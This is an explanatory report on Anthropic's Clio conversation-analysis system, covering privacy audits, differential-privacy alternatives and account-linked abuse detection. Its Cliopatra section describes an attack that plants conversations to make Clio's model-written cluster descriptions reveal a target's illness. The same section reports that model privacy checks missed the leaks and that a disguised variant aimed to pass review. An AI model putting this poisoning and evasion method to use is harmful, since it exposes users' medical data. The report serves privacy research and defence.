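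The team also tested the auditor on 1,237 examples. Of these, 607 were harmless descriptions from a real Clio run. Models and staff had added invented private details, such as names and addresses, to the other 630. The auditor classified 98% correctly, making about 25 errors. This is good evidence that it recognises the kinds of detail its makers thought to add, but weaker evidence that it catches descriptions that look harmless to a stranger and would be revealing to someone who knows the person. The audit also didn't include deliberate attempts to make Clio leak private information.

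### Cliopatra: an attack with planted conversations

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz studied that kind of attacker in *Cliopatra*, which was released in March 2026 and later accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Their attacker is an outsider who knows a person's age, gender and at least one symptom, and wants to learn the person's illness. The attacker also knows how Clio is set up and which illnesses are possible. They plant conversations through ordinary accounts, hoping that Clio will group these with the target's and name the illness in the published description.

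Most readers could not identify someone described only as a middle-aged man with a kidney infection. But a colleague who knows his age and that he has had back pain might recognise him, and so learn the diagnosis.

The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They ran it on 1,000 conversations from WildChat and added synthetic medical chats, which Claude had written from artificial patient records. They used 100 of the medical chats as targets, one at a time. Claude 3 Haiku wrote the summaries, as in Anthropic's 2024 system, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the clusters because Anthropic had retired the older Sonnet.

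In tests with Claude models and one known symptom, the strongest version of the attack identified the illness in 39% of cases. Sonnet 4.5 could guess it in 22% of cases from age, gender and that symptom alone, so Clio's output added 17 percentage points.

A more cautious variant answered only when a description seemed to name the illness. It answered in 17% of cases and was right every time, whereas guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time. Seventeen correct answers are too few to show that the method is never wrong, but they suggest that an attacker could know which answers to trust.

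The attack became much less effective as the number of conversations grew:

| Conversations analysed | Symptoms known | Targets for which the cautious variant answered (Claude models) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2% |

At 100,000 conversations, the answers were still always right, but guessing would have been right about half the time. Annamalai and colleagues consider even 2% a serious breach, because privacy should hold for every user, not just the average one. That is a reasonable standard for medical information, although judging by the table, most people in a large study would probably be safe from this attack.

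The figure in the paper's abstract is much higher, with an attacker able to extract the medical history in "up to 65%" of cases. That is the cautious variant's result when Clio runs on Qwen 3, a family of models that Anthropic didn't write Clio's instructions for. The equivalent figure for Claude is 17%.

The attack depends on the first summary mentioning the illness. Haiku's summaries did so for 49 of the 100 targets, despite an instruction to leave out personally identifiable information. The instruction gives examples such as names, locations and phone numbers, so one could argue that Haiku did what Anthropic asked. The researchers reply that the Clio paper claims the system protects privacy in a much broader sense. They also recovered secret software keys, which are plainly private, from 56 of 100 invented coding chats. But those chats asked Claude to reproduce the key exactly, which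 made a leak more likely.

When the researchers ran Clio's final model check on 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted an illness, it flagged none of them with any of the four model families they tested. It gave more than half the top grade, often because they contained no names and because age and gender are common information. Tamkin and colleagues had warned that private details might get through if several layers failed together. That seems to have happened here, since the models at each stage looked for names and other obvious identifiers.

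### The 2026 pilot and the Imperial College audit

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design Clio studies and receive the results. A Stanford laboratory studied how people divide work with Claude, an Oxford laboratory studied how people feel while using it, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time coding agents save. Each study used about 250,000 conversations. The researchers never saw the conversations, and Anthropic staff read every cluster description before sharing it.

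Anthropic also asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results. It gave them the clusters, a document defining what would count as a privacy violation, $1,000 in Claude credits and two weeks. They re-identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description contained phrases distinctive of that project. Anthropic didn't count this as a violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

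This test is better evidence than the 2024 audit about whether ordinary readers of the data could identify users, because skilled people tried to do so with real users. However, Anthropic defined success and reported the result itself. The specialists also worked from finished results, so they couldn't test what would happen if someone planted conversations beforehand.

Anthropic considers that attack possible but impractical, calling it "far out of proportion to the reward". It announces a study's sampling period only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in the random sample, form a large enough cluster, and pass automated and human review.

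Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher in the programme, or an acquaintance of one, could know the question in advance. Anthropic had considered outsiders who plant conversations and researchers who design malicious studies, but not someone who does both. The attacker's main remaining difficulty would be planting enough conversations, possibly millions, and Annamalai's team cites Anthropic's own reports of abuse on that scale. The team also built a version of the attack disguised with harmless-looking descriptions. In a test with Claude models, 1,000 conversations and five known symptoms, it still produced an answer for 25% of targets, though the team didn't try it on human reviewers.

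The reply exposes a real gap in Anthropic's reasoning, but planting many conversations isn't enough for the attack to succeed, because the target's own conversation also has to be in the sample. If a study samples one conversation in a thousand, a target with a single relevant conversation is left out 999 times in 1,000, however many the attacker plants. An attacker who targeted many people at once might have better odds, but the researchers leave that to future work.

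### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on guessing what attackers will do. A system adds random noise to its calculations so that including or excluding any one conversation barely changes the probability of any result. Formally, a randomised system $M$ is differentially private if, for every two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ by one conversation and every set of possible results $E$,

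$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose $\delta$ is zero and Clio would have a 1% chance of publishing a description that mentions kidney infections if your conversation were absent. With $\varepsilon = 1$, including your conversation could raise that chance to at most 2.7%. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the same calculation gives 148%, which doesn't limit the chance because it is above 100%.

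In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a system like Clio that meets this definition. Kairouz, a Google researcher, co-wrote both *Urania* and *Cliopatra*. Urania summarises and embeds conversations much as Clio does, but adds noise when it calculates the cluster centres and sizes, and drops clusters that appear too small. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each cluster's description from the most common keywords without seeing any conversations. Even if a model ignored its instructions, one conversation could change only a few noisy counts.

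The noise makes the results much less detailed. The researchers compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset. Urania produced about 3,700 clusters at the loosest privacy setting and about 300 at the strictest, and its topic-coverage score fell from 0.723 to 0.078. A slight tightening from the loosest setting cut the number of clusters by 11% but coverage by 36%, which suggests that the noise removes some kinds of topic more than others.

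Adding the $\varepsilon$ values of the parts gives a total of about 5 for the strictest setting and about 17 for the loosest. The guarantee at 17 is extremely weak, because $e^{17}$ is about 24 million. Actual leakage may be far lower than the guarantee allows, but the evidence for that would again come from experiments rather than the mathematics.

Urania's descriptions are also vaguer. The Clio copy placed a conversation about whether the assistant spoke Russian under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania placed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A model used as a judge still rated Urania's descriptions better 62% to 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues suspect that people would be more sensitive to the lost detail than the model was.

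The Urania paper's own privacy test found little difference between Urania and a copy of Clio. The test tried to detect whether one sensitive conversation was in a set of 100, with a score of 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect detection. The score was 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for the Clio copy, and with 200 runs a gap that small could be luck. The Cliopatra attack showed a much clearer difference. When the attack gave an answer with Claude models, it was right every time against Clio but only 48% of the time against Urania, even with an $\varepsilon$ of 25.

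Urania's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation rather than to each user. Someone who discusses an illness in ten conversations gets a much weaker guarantee, because in the worst case the effective $\varepsilon$ is ten times as large. Liu and colleagues leave a guarantee for each user to future work.

Despite these drawbacks, formal privacy still has some uses. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes how Google applied Urania to real conversations in which people asked its Nano Banana model to create or edit images. Noise obscures broad trends like these less than it obscures rare topics. It would make the method poorly suited to catching spammers, though, because investigators need to know exactly which accounts are in a cluster.

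### Linking clusters to accounts

Anthropic says its definition of a privacy violation doesn't cover its internal use of the system, so the Imperial audit didn't cover that use either. Perfect scores on the tests above therefore wouldn't settle whether Anthropic should run the safety version.

The argument for the safety version is that staff can't stop a network like the spam ring without comparing and identifying accounts. Clio also lets staff choose which conversations to read. Without it, they would have to read many more conversations at random or let this kind of abuse continue. Access is restricted, and Tamkin and colleagues say Clio doesn't support analysis by geography, which removes one way of singling out a community.

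Anthropic also chose to disclose the system rather than keep it secret. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find Clio invasive and trust AI assistants less as a result, and they present openness as part of the remedy. They consulted civil-society organisations during development and say they made changes in response, including broader tests in other languages. They don't name the organisations or publish their comments, so readers can't tell whether any objected to linking results to accounts.

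Telling users that their data will be analysed is different from getting their consent. Anthropic's June 2024 privacy policy, which took effect before the company found the spam network, lists detecting misuse and fraud among its reasons for processing data, separately from cases where users consent. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) let consumers choose whether their chats help train its models. Even if they decline, the company may analyse conversations flagged for safety review and use them to train its enforcement models, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026).

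Anthropic could hardly let people opt out of abuse detection, because spammers would opt out too. But it could explain the system more prominently. Its help page on Clio describes the research version's protections at length and mentions the account-linked version only in the last paragraph. In an interview that Willison transcribed in part, a member of the Clio team was confident that the company could use Clio in keeping with the "spirit of privacy" people expect from Claude. That assurance is easier to accept when Clio is counting web-development questions than when it can lead staff to a particular person's chats.

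### Wider monitoring and government requests

A tool that finds spam by topic can also find conversations on any other topic. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports a study of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. These aggregate figures don't show that Anthropic watched anyone's political views. But the safety version differs from the research version mainly in having fewer protections, so largely company policy keeps political conversations from being traced to accounts.

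Governments could also try to use such a system. An agency requesting a person's chats normally has to know whose account it wants. With Clio, it could instead start with a subject and find the accounts that discussed it. Tamkin and colleagues say that government access to data came up in their consultations, but they don't say what the experts recommended.

Anthropic says that US requests for user data can come as subpoenas or court orders, and that it may disclose data without them in emergencies involving a risk of death or serious injury. Its privacy policy from 8 July 2026 is broader, allowing disclosure to law enforcement and others when Anthropic believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property, address fraud or other illegal activity, or enforce its terms. The previous policy already allowed some disclosures to protect safety and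 prevent fraud, and Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the new wording as a clarification. *Polémica con Claude por su nueva política de privacidad* (Erard, 2026) reported a controversy over sharing personal data with the police. The new wording matters for account-linked analysis because it permits disclosure to enforce Anthropic's terms.

### Wrongful suspicion and the lack of public criticism

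If an honest shed dealer's requests resemble a spam ring's, a stranger may read the dealer's conversations, even if the review then clears the dealer. Since November 2026, Anthropic has also been able to restrict an account on suspicion alone.

Clearing a flagged account can mean giving up more privacy. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that the company may ask for a passport or driver's licence and a selfie. An Anthropic spokesperson said this would apply to a small group of users whose accounts were flagged but not banned, and would give them a way to appeal. An appeal is better than a silent ban, and identity checks make it harder to run hundreds of accounts. But a wrongly suspected customer would have to link their legal name and face to an account that may not have been connected to either before.

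Few people appear to have publicly criticised the spam bans themselves, and no named critic appears to have argued that Anthropic should have left the accounts alone. Willison's post at the launch mostly described the system. Spammers attract little sympathy, and Anthropic has published too little about the accounts for outsiders to dispute any particular ban.

Critics have paid more attention to training. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* criticises Anthropic's decision to train on consumers' chats unless they opt out, and reports that six leading US companies use people's chats to improve their models. The article is about training, not abuse detection, but its concern about whether people understand what happens to their conversations also applies to Clio.
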